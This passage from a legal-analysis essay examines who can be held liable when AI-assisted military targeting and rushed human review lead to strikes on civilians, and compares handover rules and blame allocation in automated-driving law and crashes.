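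Some writers also blame the way the military used software. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that failing to ensure a system's data are recent would itself violate the duty to take precautions. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* would extend the duty to verify to the accuracy and reliability of the AI system. Both are sensible readings of Article 57, but the duty to check old data would be the same if the data had come from a paper map.

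The analyses by Human Rights Watch, Just Security, Boothby and Kumar date from March and April, before CNN reported in July that commanders had ignored alerts and Bloomberg reported in September that President Trump's demands had shortened the planning. Just Security had assumed that nobody in the chain appeared to know the building was a school, and had found no evidence of a specific warning.

If the reports are accurate, the alerts badly weaken the excuse that there was no time to verify the target, because they had already marked this file as doubtful. They do not prove that anyone knew about the school, because they indicated only that the intelligence was old.

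Given the reported pressure from the president, an officer at Central Command could say that the deadline came from above and that he did his best in the days he had. That might be a fair defence for him, but it would not help the United States, because a president's decisions are the state's own under international law.

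## Who can be held liable for a wrongful strike?

The state is usually the easiest party to hold responsible for a wrongful strike, because its responsibility does not depend on what any one person was thinking. Criminal cases against individuals are much harder, because a prosecutor has to prove a guilty state of mind, and a reviewer who had one minute to look at a file often did not know it was wrong. Families also have difficulty suing for money, because US law protects the government, and to some extent its contractors, from lawsuits over combat.

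### The reviewer who approved the target

Suppose again that a reviewer approves a strike on a clinic that the target file lists as a warehouse. Whether she has committed a war crime depends mostly on what she knew. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 generally requires that a crime be committed with "intent and knowledge". People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know a fact if they are aware of it.

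Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element. This exception covers most mistaken strikes. For example, a reviewer who honestly believes a clinic is a warehouse does not intend to attack a civilian building. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, conclude that she lacks that intent even if her belief was unreasonable.

If the reviewer approved the file in ten seconds and missed the date showing that the picture was two years old, she was probably negligent, meaning that she took less care than a reasonable reviewer would have. Negligence is not enough for the war crime of attacking civilians. A failure to take precautions is not a war crime in itself either, as Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm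 research institute SIPRI. A court could at most treat the failure as evidence that someone meant to hit civilians.

A shorter review window makes a conviction even less likely because the reviewer can find out less about the target. When guilt depends on knowledge, reviewers have an incentive to learn less, since that lowers their criminal risk. Some legal systems limit this effect. US courts, for example, can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. But a reviewer who couldn't confirm a fact because her superiors gave her only a minute has not deliberately avoided confirming it.

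National law can also punish carelessness. According to Bo and colleagues, some states punish certain war crimes committed negligently, and ordinary US laws on negligent killing could cover some conduct in war. US military law compares the accused with a reasonably careful person "under the same or similar circumstances", so a one-minute limit would also help the reviewer's defense under this standard.

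The US military tends to discipline service members for wrongful strikes rather than prosecute them. In 2015 a US gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military disciplined sixteen service members but charged nobody, because it found that none of them knew they were striking a medical facility. Hathaway and Khan write that, to their knowledge, nobody has ever held US service members criminally responsible for mistakes of this kind in the counterterrorism campaigns.

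Soldiers are also immune from ordinary murder charges for acts that comply with the law of armed conflict. For people without this immunity, mistaking a civilian target for a military one may be little defence. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murdering the 298 people on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, even though it thought the missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft.

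When a reviewer is on the loop, the strike goes ahead unless she stops it. If time runs out while she is still reading, her contribution is an omission. The drafters of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions, and lawyers still dispute whether failing to stop an unlawful attack counts as committing a war crime.

### When does approval without checking become a crime?

If the reviewer sees a warning that the record is out of date, realises that the building may no longer be a warehouse, and approves the strike anyway, she may have been reckless. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk.

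Article 85 of Additional Protocol I applies when someone "wilfully" attacks civilians and causes death or serious injury. According to the Red Cross commentary, a person acts wilfully if they accept the possibility of a result "without being certain" of it. Trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal adopted this reading in the case of General Galić, holding that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence.

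The Rome Statute is stricter, because its drafters considered recklessness and left it out. One panel of ICC judges tried to read a version of it into Article 30 in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, but the Appeals Chamber rejected that reading in 2014. Some scholars still argue that the word "intentionally" in the article on war crimes could cover a person who accepts a high probability of hitting civilians.

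Hathaway and Khan argue that the ICC's standard should not bind other courts. The ICC takes only the gravest cases, and only when national courts fail to act, so its founders had a reason to set a higher standard. Article 10 of the ICC's statute also preserves other international law. This is a good argument that national courts may punish recklessness, but it is weaker proof that customary law already makes recklessness punishable everywhere. Much of the evidence for that comes from the Red Cross and international tribunals, and states have rarely prosecuted their own forces for recklessness.

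The law professor Jens Ohlin worries that counting recklessness as intent would criminalise lawful collateral damage, since attackers often know that a strike on a real military target will kill some civilians. Hathaway and Khan treat these as separate issues, and the clinic example illustrates the difference. An attacker who accepts proportionate civilian harm beside a missile store is aiming at a military target, but a reviewer who doesn't care whether the building is a missile store may not be. Ohlin would prefer a new war crime of recklessly attacking civilians, which would end the argument over what "wilfully" means.

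| What the reviewer believed about the clinic | Rome Statute | "Wilfully", if recklessness counts |
|---|---|---|
| It was a warehouse, after every check she had time for | No crime | No crime |
| It was a warehouse, but she carelessly missed the old date | No crime | No crime |
| It might well be civilian, but she approved it anyway | Probably no crime | Possibly a crime |
| It was almost certainly a clinic | A crime | A crime if people die or suffer serious injury |

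It is harder to judge a reviewer who has no doubt about any particular target but knows that the software is often wrong. Suppose one in ten of its picks is wrong, roughly the rate Israeli intelligence staff found when they checked Lavender's picks by hand. If she approves 100 targets without checking them, and the errors are independent, the chance that all are correct is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. She can be practically certain that she has approved at least one wrong target.

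This certainty may matter little in court. Hathaway and Khan point out that investigators decide whether a crime took place one incident at a time, and for any single strike she knew only of a 10% risk. That might be enough under the Red Cross reading, because she accepted the possibility. It might not meet the standard the Yugoslavia tribunal used for people who give orders. In the case of the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, the tribunal required awareness of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime would follow.

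Lack of time is a partial answer to a charge of recklessness. Alex Whiting, a former ICC prosecutor, describes the typical reckless commander as one who "had time to reflect but was simply indifferent" to whether targets were military. A reviewer with 86 seconds per file hardly fits that description. But she can reject a doubtful file, or send it back, about as quickly as she can approve it. If she saw a warning and was free to refuse, lack of time doesn't explain why she approved the strike, even though it explains why she didn't resolve her doubt.

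### The commander who set the pace

A commander who orders a thousand strikes in a day, with 86 seconds to review each one, has not ordered anyone to attack civilians. Under the *Blaškić* standard, to convict him for giving the order, a prosecutor would have to show that he was aware of a substantial likelihood that his subordinates would commit a crime in carrying it out.

*Command responsibility* is the other main route to liability. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so this seems like a good way to hold a careless commander liable.

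A commander can be held responsible under Article 28 of the Rome Statute only if a subordinate has committed a crime. A reviewer who was merely negligent has committed no war crime, so her commander cannot be held responsible under that article. A short review time that helps to clear the reviewer can therefore also help to clear the commander who imposed it.

Some writers have suggested treating an autonomous weapon as the subordinate under the doctrine of command responsibility. As Bo and colleagues explain, critics reply that a subordinate's offence requires a state of mind, which a machine lacks. The suggestion would be of little use for decision-support software anyway, since a person approves each strike.

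Article 28 is more useful if the commander knows that reviewers are approving files they doubt. If reckless approval counts as a crime under the applicable law, he has to try to stop it, for example by lengthening reviews, ordering rechecks of flagged files or disciplining people who ignore warnings. The ICC would probably not hold him liable for failing to do so, because under its stricter test the reckless reviewer has committed no crime.

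A short review window can also be evidence against the commander personally. He may have had weeks to plan, and if his staff told him that reviewers were missing schools and clinics because they had only one minute, keeping the limit suggests that he accepted the risk. The reported alerts at Minab are the nearest public example. If senior commanders ignored them for the sake of speed, a prosecutor would have some evidence of recklessness, where that is enough for liability. The prosecutor would still need to show that a particular commander understood the alert to mean that the building might be civilian, which would be difficult if he had seen the same alert on hundreds of valid targets.

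Commanders can also lose their posts or face charges under military law for neglecting their duties. These penalties don't require proof of a war crime, so they are the more realistic response to a commander whose only fault was setting a pace that left too little time for review.

### The lawyer and the developer

States that have joined Additional Protocol I must make legal advisers available to their commanders. The Protocol does not create a separate offence for a lawyer who gives wrong advice, but the lawyer could be guilty of aiding a war crime. A precedent for convicting military lawyers dates from 1948, when US judges at Nuremberg found Rudolf Lehmann, the top lawyer at the German armed forces' high command, guilty of helping to draft criminal orders.

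Under the Rome Statute, a person who aids a crime is liable only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Customary law may be less demanding. In the case of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia, the Special Court for Sierra Leone held that knowledge of the consequences was enough. A lawyer who has a minute to review the clinic's file and sees only the word "warehouse" meets neither test.

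The lawyer who approved the review procedure is in a different position because she had more time. If she advised beforehand that a one-minute look at an old file would satisfy the duty to verify targets, that would be poor advice about a fixed building, but a prosecutor would still have to connect it to a crime and show that she had the required purpose or knowledge. Professional discipline seems more likely than criminal liability.

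Software developers are even further from the strike. An engineer who removes the "last checked" date from the reviewer's screen may make the strike on the clinic more likely without wanting or expecting it. A war crime also needs a sufficient connection to an armed conflict, which is harder to show if he wrote the code years before the war than if he updated it during the fighting. Bo and colleagues add that several teams and companies may have built different parts of a system, which makes it hard to establish whose decision mattered.

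A short review window makes the developer's choices more important. A reviewer who has a minute, rather than an hour, to check other databases probably relies on whatever the screen shows first. This strengthens the causal link between the missing date and the strike. It does not establish the mental element, except perhaps for a developer who knows that the software is steering strikes toward civilians and chooses not to change it.

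### Can victims sue the company?

The ICC can try only people, so a company's main legal risk is a civil lawsuit. Families of people killed on Iran Air 655 brought one in *Koohi v. United States*. They sued the US government over the conduct of the *Vincennes* crew, and they sued several companies that had helped build the Aegis system, claiming that it was defectively designed.

In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against the plaintiffs. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government over many wrongful acts by its employees, but not over the military's combatant activities in time of war. The court applied this exception even though Congress had not declared war. It reasoned that US forces owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they target in combat, even when they target them by mistake. It extended the same protection to the manufacturers. The court therefore did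 not have to decide whether the crew had used its few minutes well.

Contractors also have a defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a Marine who drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outward. A manufacturer can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government about dangers known to it but not to the government.

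In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed military contractors' protection from lawsuits in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* A 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan had killed five people and permanently disabled Winston Hencely, a soldier. The bomber worked at the base under the contractor Fluor, and the Army blamed the attack mainly on Fluor's poor supervision. Hencely sued the company, and six of the nine justices held that federal law did not block his suit because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about.

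The three dissenting justices feared that such negligence suits against military contractors would draw courts into judging wartime decisions and force the military to hand over sensitive documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026). Congress could still pass a law restoring broader protection for contractors.

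Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* points out that plaintiffs can still look for a gap between what the government wanted and what the company did. For targeting software, much would depend on the details of the contract. If the Pentagon told the company to remove the "last checked" date, the company would probably have a good defence. It would be more exposed if the contract required the date and an update removed it. It might also lose the *Boyle* defence if it knew that reviewers were failing to notice old records because the date was missing and said nothing.

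It is unclear how much of *Koohi* is still good law. Its protection for manufacturers came from the combat exception, and the Supreme Court has now repeated that the exception does not itself cover contractors. But Hencely was an American soldier suing over the supervision of an employee. A court could still hold that a software company owes no duty of care to people whom US forces attack.

A short review window would probably help the company that built the targeting tool. It could argue that it designed the tool for careful analysts and that the military chose to give them 20 seconds. Courts still refuse to examine that kind of military decision. The victims' families would have a stronger case if they could show a defect that would have misled even a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

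### The state

The state is responsible for the conduct of its reviewers, lawyers and commanders, even if they exceed their orders, because the conduct of armed forces counts as the conduct of the state. A private developer's conduct counts only in narrower circumstances, for example if the developer acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. This distinction often makes little difference after a strike, because the state is responsible for its own decision to use the developer's software.

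A claimant against the state doesn't need to find one guilty person. If an analyst never corrected the record, a developer hid its date and a commander cut the review to a minute, each may have a good defence to a criminal charge, but the state can still have failed to take feasible precautions.

The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, whose analysis Hathaway and Khan discuss, thinks the law of armed conflict excuses a state for an honest mistake if the mistake was reasonable. He argues that an honest but unreasonable mistake is not excused, because it means the attacker failed to take feasible precautions. He considers NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade an unreasonable mistake, since the attackers could have done plenty to avoid it. Lawyers who treat distinction as an objective rule dispute his view of reasonable mistakes.

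States also disagree about malfunctions. In talks on autonomous weapons, the United States said that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such" (international humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict). Switzerland said that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons and for the resulting harm, even when a malfunction is the cause. The US position is reasonable for a fault nobody could have foreseen. It is less convincing if the state skipped tests that would have revealed the fault or gave its reviewers no time to notice it.

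A short review window is therefore a better defense for the reviewer than for the state. If the state chose to allow so little time for reviewing a strike on a fixed building, it will struggle to argue that the resulting mistake was reasonable.

Hathaway and Khan write that nothing in the law "provides greater latitude in case of time-sensitive targets". This is true of the mental element for a war crime, but not of the duty to take feasible precautions.

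Hathaway and Khan also argue that a pattern of mistakes can be reckless even when no single mistake is. They examined more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. In these files, the military attributed 4% of the cases it accepted as credible to mistaken identity. At the sites New York Times reporters visited, mistaken identity was a major factor in 17%. If a state keeps finding that rushed reviewers confuse families with fighters and changes nothing, it is hard to call the next such strike bad luck. Hathaway and Khan think making states fix these systems would prevent more deaths than prosecuting more individuals.

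A state that breaks the rules owes full reparation, which can include compensation and an acknowledgment of the wrong, but reparation can be hard to obtain. In 1989, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Iran Air 655, relying on aviation treaties and later also on a 1955 friendship treaty. The friendship treaty ended in 2019, and the aviation treaties do not cover a strike on a school, so Iran has no obvious way to bring a similar case over Minab. The International Criminal Court is also unlikely to help, because neither Iran nor the United States has joined it.

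### Paying without admitting fault

The United States settled the Iran Air case in 1996 by agreeing to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims, or about $250,000 each, without accepting legal liability. Lawyers call such a payment *ex gratia*, meaning the payer presents it as voluntary. The US military has also made smaller condolence payments after strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan.

These payments can reach families without a trial, but the government decides whether to pay and how much. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026), a law professor who has long proposed ways to compensate civilians for accidents in war, argues for more dependable compensation. She accepts that nobody should go to prison for a war crime they did not commit wilfully, and that a state is not responsible under international law if it did nothing wrongful. But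 together these rules leave a loophole for accidents, and even a successful prosecution does not guarantee victims any money.

The loophole is probably smaller in law than Crootof suggests. If Milanovic is right, many mistaken strikes are wrongful because the mistake was unreasonable, so the state already owes reparation for them. In practice the loophole is very wide, because victims seldom have a court that will hear their claims. Crootof also describes US military contractors as indemnified against product liability, which now looks too broad given the *Hencely* ruling, issued the day before her article came out.

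Compensation that does not require proof of a crime would be particularly useful after a rushed review, because a victim's family would not have to prove what a reviewer was thinking during a one-minute review in a secret facility. The family would still have to prove who carried out the strike and that the dead were civilians, and the military might dispute these claims.

Crootof hopes that having to pay would also make militaries more careful, but the amounts may be too small for that. At the Iran Air rate, a strike that killed ten civilians would cost $2.5 million, roughly the price of a Tomahawk missile. A government willing to spend that on the weapon might be willing to pay as much again to move quickly. The official recognition and the public record of each payment might matter more to it than the money.

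### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think automation can leave nobody who deserves blame. In a 2004 article, Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Machines that learn after leaving the factory may act in ways that neither the maker nor the operator could foresee. He called the result a *responsibility gap*.

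Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon killed people who were surrendering, there might be no one who could fairly be held responsible. The programmer may have warned everyone about the weapon's limits, the commander could not control what it did, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

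Many lawyers and ethicists reply that a commander who releases a weapon whose behavior he cannot predict has knowingly accepted the risk. He is responsible for releasing it, much as someone who fires an inaccurate rocket into a town is responsible for where it lands. This argument is strong if he knew the weapon was unpredictable, but weaker if the maker or his superiors assured him that it was reliable, in which case they may deserve the blame.

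Others focus on institutions. Bo and colleagues report that some experts want one commander to answer for the whole decision, while others see compliance with the law as a shared task. Under either view, the state has to organise the chain of command so that someone is in charge of each part of the decision. A state can also be responsible when no individual is. Sparrow might reasonably answer that paying compensation is not the same as someone deserving blame for a death.

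Decision-support software can leave the same problem in place, even though a person approves every strike. A reviewer with 20 seconds and a single screen is in much the same position as Sparrow's commander. She is formally in charge of a result she can barely influence, and it would be unfair to blame her merely because she was the last person to press a button.

The reviewer lacked control because other people decided how many targets she would review, what she would see and whether she could ask for more time, not because a machine behaved unpredictably. If those people knew that her check could not catch serious errors, they are responsible for relying on it, even when no criminal law covers what they did.

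Liability is harder to assign when nobody clearly decided to shorten the reviews. One officer may raise the number of targets, another may lose half his analysts to a different task, and a third may remove a check that seemed redundant. Each change could be sensible by itself, and the officers may not realise that together they have cut each review to a minute. It would be unfair to treat any one of them as though he had planned the result. Their superiors could still have measured how long reviews were taking, and the state is responsible if it never assigned anyone to do so.

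## How do other fields assign blame when a machine leaves a person little time?

The law on automated driving addresses this problem most directly, because a car that drives itself may have to return control to someone who was watching a film a moment earlier. International rules require some of these cars to give the driver time to take over, and to stop safely if the driver doesn't respond. A British law that is not yet fully in force would also protect the driver from prosecution during that time. In two fatal American crashes that such rules did not cover, the person at the wheel received most of the blame, although investigators and a jury also found fault with the companies.

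### Ten seconds' notice

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval standards for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways at up to 130 km/h. When the system can no longer handle the driving, it issues a *transition demand*, a signal that the driver must take control. If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts before it begins to stop.

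The car keeps driving throughout the demand, even after ten seconds, and the driver can still take over while it is slowing down. The signal must become more insistent within four seconds, and any film on the car's own screen must switch off at once. The system must also monitor whether the driver is available before a takeover is needed, using at least two signs such as blinking or head movements.

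At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at the regulation's normal limit of 4 metres per second squared takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. The car must be able to stop before reaching any event that is known in advance, such as its motorway exit. At a steady 130 km/h, the demand therefore has to start about 520 metres before the event.

Some problems leave a person no time to react, and the regulation does not rely on a person to solve them. After a severe failure, the car may start its stopping manoeuvre immediately. If a collision is imminent, the car itself must brake or swerve.

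The ten-second rule still appears to apply. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), which tracks the regulation, lists four later supplements up to June 2025 and describes none as changing the rule. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted a broader regulation on automated driving and 92 amendments that adapt existing rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). A Council of the EU document had listed Regulation 157 among those the forum might amend.

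The new UN regulation on driverless vehicles keeps the same basic approach. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a post by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the system must check that a person is ready before it transfers control, and must reach a safe state if nobody responds. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says the new rules were expected to take effect in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. January is more plausible for the regulation and the amendments, since UN vehicle regulations normally need about six months to take effect.

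### When does the driver become responsible again?

Regulation 157 sets design requirements for manufacturers but does not determine who is guilty after a crash. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* links design to guilt. It calls the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car the *user-in-charge*, and the time they have to respond to a demand to take control the *transition period*. The government must set requirements to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that this period is long enough for the person to prepare and take control, and that the car copes safely if they never do.

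Under the Act's second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), a user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives itself until the transition period ends. If that period is ten seconds and the car hits a van after six, the user has not committed a driving offence, but if it hits the van after twelve while the user is still watching the film, they can be prosecuted. The exception is a crash that happened because the car failed to deal safely with the user not taking over.

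The most useful provision covers a person who takes over too late to prevent a crash. Suppose the user grabs the wheel after five seconds, when the car is already heading for a barrier. They remain protected if the crash results from what the car did earlier, unless their own driving after taking over fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributed to the crash.

The user has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. A user who cannot get the car's data might therefore lose a protection they were entitled to.

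The Act does not specify how many seconds the transition period must last. The government's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, describes the period as the time a user needs to regain situational awareness. It has also raised the possibility of a minimum interval, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*. The text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, updated to 12 June 2026, still listed the part with the handover requirements as not in force. Five days later the government opened a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on the safety principles it needs before it can authorise any car. CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, according to its *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Since the immunity covers only authorised cars, drivers cannot rely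 on it yet.

Germany's road traffic law, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, last amended in May 2026, requires an automated car to signal the driver to take over with "ausreichender Zeitreserve", or sufficient time in reserve. Drivers may turn their attention away from the road but must stay alert enough to respond. When signalled, they must take over "unverzüglich", which German civil law defines as without culpable delay, so a driver who needs a few seconds to understand the traffic has not necessarily broken the rule.

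The German law is stricter on drivers than the British one in two ways. The person at the wheel is still the driver under both laws, but the German rules on automated driving contain no equivalent of the British immunity for how the car drives itself. German drivers must also take over without a demand from the system if the system obviously can no longer work as intended.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel and was supposed to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019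 report.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The lidar, a laser sensor, detected her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The software switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as unknown again and planned to steer around her |
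| 1.2 | It recognised a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second pause before any braking |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second pause so the car would not brake hard for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

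Vasquez had a fifth of a second after the alarm, far less than the drivers in the takeover experiments needed to understand a traffic scene. But her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alarm, and doing so would have given her several seconds. The Tempe police concluded that an attentive operator could have avoided the crash.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to address their complacency, and it attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in the car some months earlier, and it rarely checked the footage from the cameras that filmed its operators. The NTSB's other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk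 while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The criminal case was much narrower. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. Police said a television show had been streaming on her phone, but her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation.

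The two outcomes are consistent. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) points out that finding a probable cause is a different task from proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The NTSB could list five or six failures by different people and organisations, but a prosecutor needed one defendant whose conduct met the definition of an offence. A video of someone looking down is also much easier to present to a jury than evidence of a poor safety culture.

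The prosecution was defensible, since Vasquez had neglected the one task she was there to do. The overall result is harder to defend, because only she got a criminal record, even though Uber had decided that one person should watch a mostly reliable machine for hours and had good reason to expect lapses.

### A jury divides the fault

Civil courts can divide responsibility in ways criminal courts cannot. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

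McGee admitted he had not been watching the road, and his foot was on the accelerator. Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had monitored their attention poorly, and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million. The company said it would appeal.

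One jury's percentages do not bind other courts, and a different jury might have divided the fault differently. The verdict is still instructive because the Miami jury held the company responsible as well as McGee, even though Autopilot never relieved him of his duty to watch the road. Under the UN's separate regulation on driver assistance, the driver likewise remains responsible because such systems do not completely take over the driving, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

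Families of people killed in a mistaken strike would struggle to win such a verdict, because the combat exception and the contractors' defences can end a case before a jury hears evidence about the software's design.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term *moral crumple zone* describes what happened to Vasquez. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) develops the idea mainly from two accidents.

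In 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down after a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room had gone out, which the operators took to mean that the valve was closed, but it meant only that the plant had sent a signal to close it. With more than a hundred alarms going off, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Early accounts stressed operator error, although the display had misled the operators about the most important fact, which was that the valve was still open.

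The second was Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and sounded again when he began to lower the nose, so the correct action seemed to be making things worse. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite the accident as an example of a problem with the human interface. Elish argues that public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them less practiced at flying by hand.

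One objection is that these operators had more control than the metaphor suggests. The Air France crew had a little over four minutes between the autopilot disconnecting and the crash, and could have saved the aircraft by lowering the nose early enough. Vasquez could have looked up. Elish does not claim that such people are blameless, but her concept offers no way to judge how much blame is fair. That requires knowing what the person could have seen and done in the time available.

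It is also unclear how common the pattern is. Elish chose a few striking cases, and the official inquiries into them were fairer than the headlines. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, for example, criticised the operators' actions but also their training, the control room and the regulator. Elish does have some experimental support. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a human and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the human more. The Benavides jury also assigned the human a larger percentage of the fault, though its punitive damages did not follow that division.

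The pattern fits military cases less well. The Navy withdrew the only letter of censure over the *Vincennes*, investigators cleared the Patriot crew of negligence, and no one faced charges over the Kunduz hospital. The operators escaped serious punishment, but blame did not move up to the people who had designed the system or set the pace. A target reviewer might become a scapegoat, but on this record it is at least as likely that nobody will be held responsible.

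### What carries over to a target reviewer?

The closest civilian counterpart to a target reviewer is the remote supervisor of a driverless car under German law. When the car cannot pass an obstacle without breaking a traffic rule, it stops in a safe place, proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data about the situation. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are sufficient to judge it and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The car's operator must store the times of these approvals.

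A military could adopt the same condition. A reviewer would approve a strike only if the file contained enough recent information to judge it, and would otherwise have to reject it or send it back. A two-year-old picture of the clinic that the file lists as a warehouse would fail that test, even if the reviewer had no particular reason to be suspicious. Refusal would then be the normal response to a poor file, so a reviewer would not need to justify it to an impatient commander.

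The British rule on inherited situations also applies well to military targeting. A reviewer given a misleading file and one minute to assess it would be responsible only for how she used that minute, while the commander and the software's designers would be responsible for the time limit and the file.

Other parts of the civilian system are harder for militaries to copy. An approval authority has to accept evidence that the handover works before a manufacturer can sell a car with automated lane keeping. The British law also requires a named company to take general responsibility for each self-driving car's continued safety. Militaries mostly approve their own systems, and no one has a comparable duty for the suggestions targeting software makes. Injured road users can also take their claims to a public court, where a manufacturer may have to disclose its data.

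The tasks differ too, because a driver who looks up sees the actual road, whereas a target reviewer may see only what the software and other analysts have put in the file. Ten seconds may be enough to notice a lorry ahead, but that is no guide to how long a reviewer needs to find out whether a building has become a school. An enemy may also be trying to deceive the reviewer, which is rarely a problem for drivers.

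The biggest question is whether withholding fire is equivalent to stopping the car, and for a fixed building it usually is. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a listed barracks is now a school with 150 people inside. Striking it without a check puts an expected three lives at risk, so waiting a day for a new image would be as bad only if the delay led to about three deaths. The law does not reduce to this calculation, but few barracks are dangerous enough for a day's delay to lead to that many deaths.

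Stopping a car also carries risk, since a car that halts in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. This is why Regulation 157 calls the procedure a "minimum risk manoeuvre". Lawmakers accept that risk because driving on without a competent driver would usually be more dangerous.

Withholding fire is a much worse fallback when a missile is approaching or a launcher is about to fire, because people may die in the attack. An air defence crew may have other options, such as passing the target to another battery with a better view or ordering people into shelters, but there will not always be time for these. When there is not, there may be no safe default, and the system's designers have to decide in advance whether to risk firing on the wrong target or failing to stop an attack.

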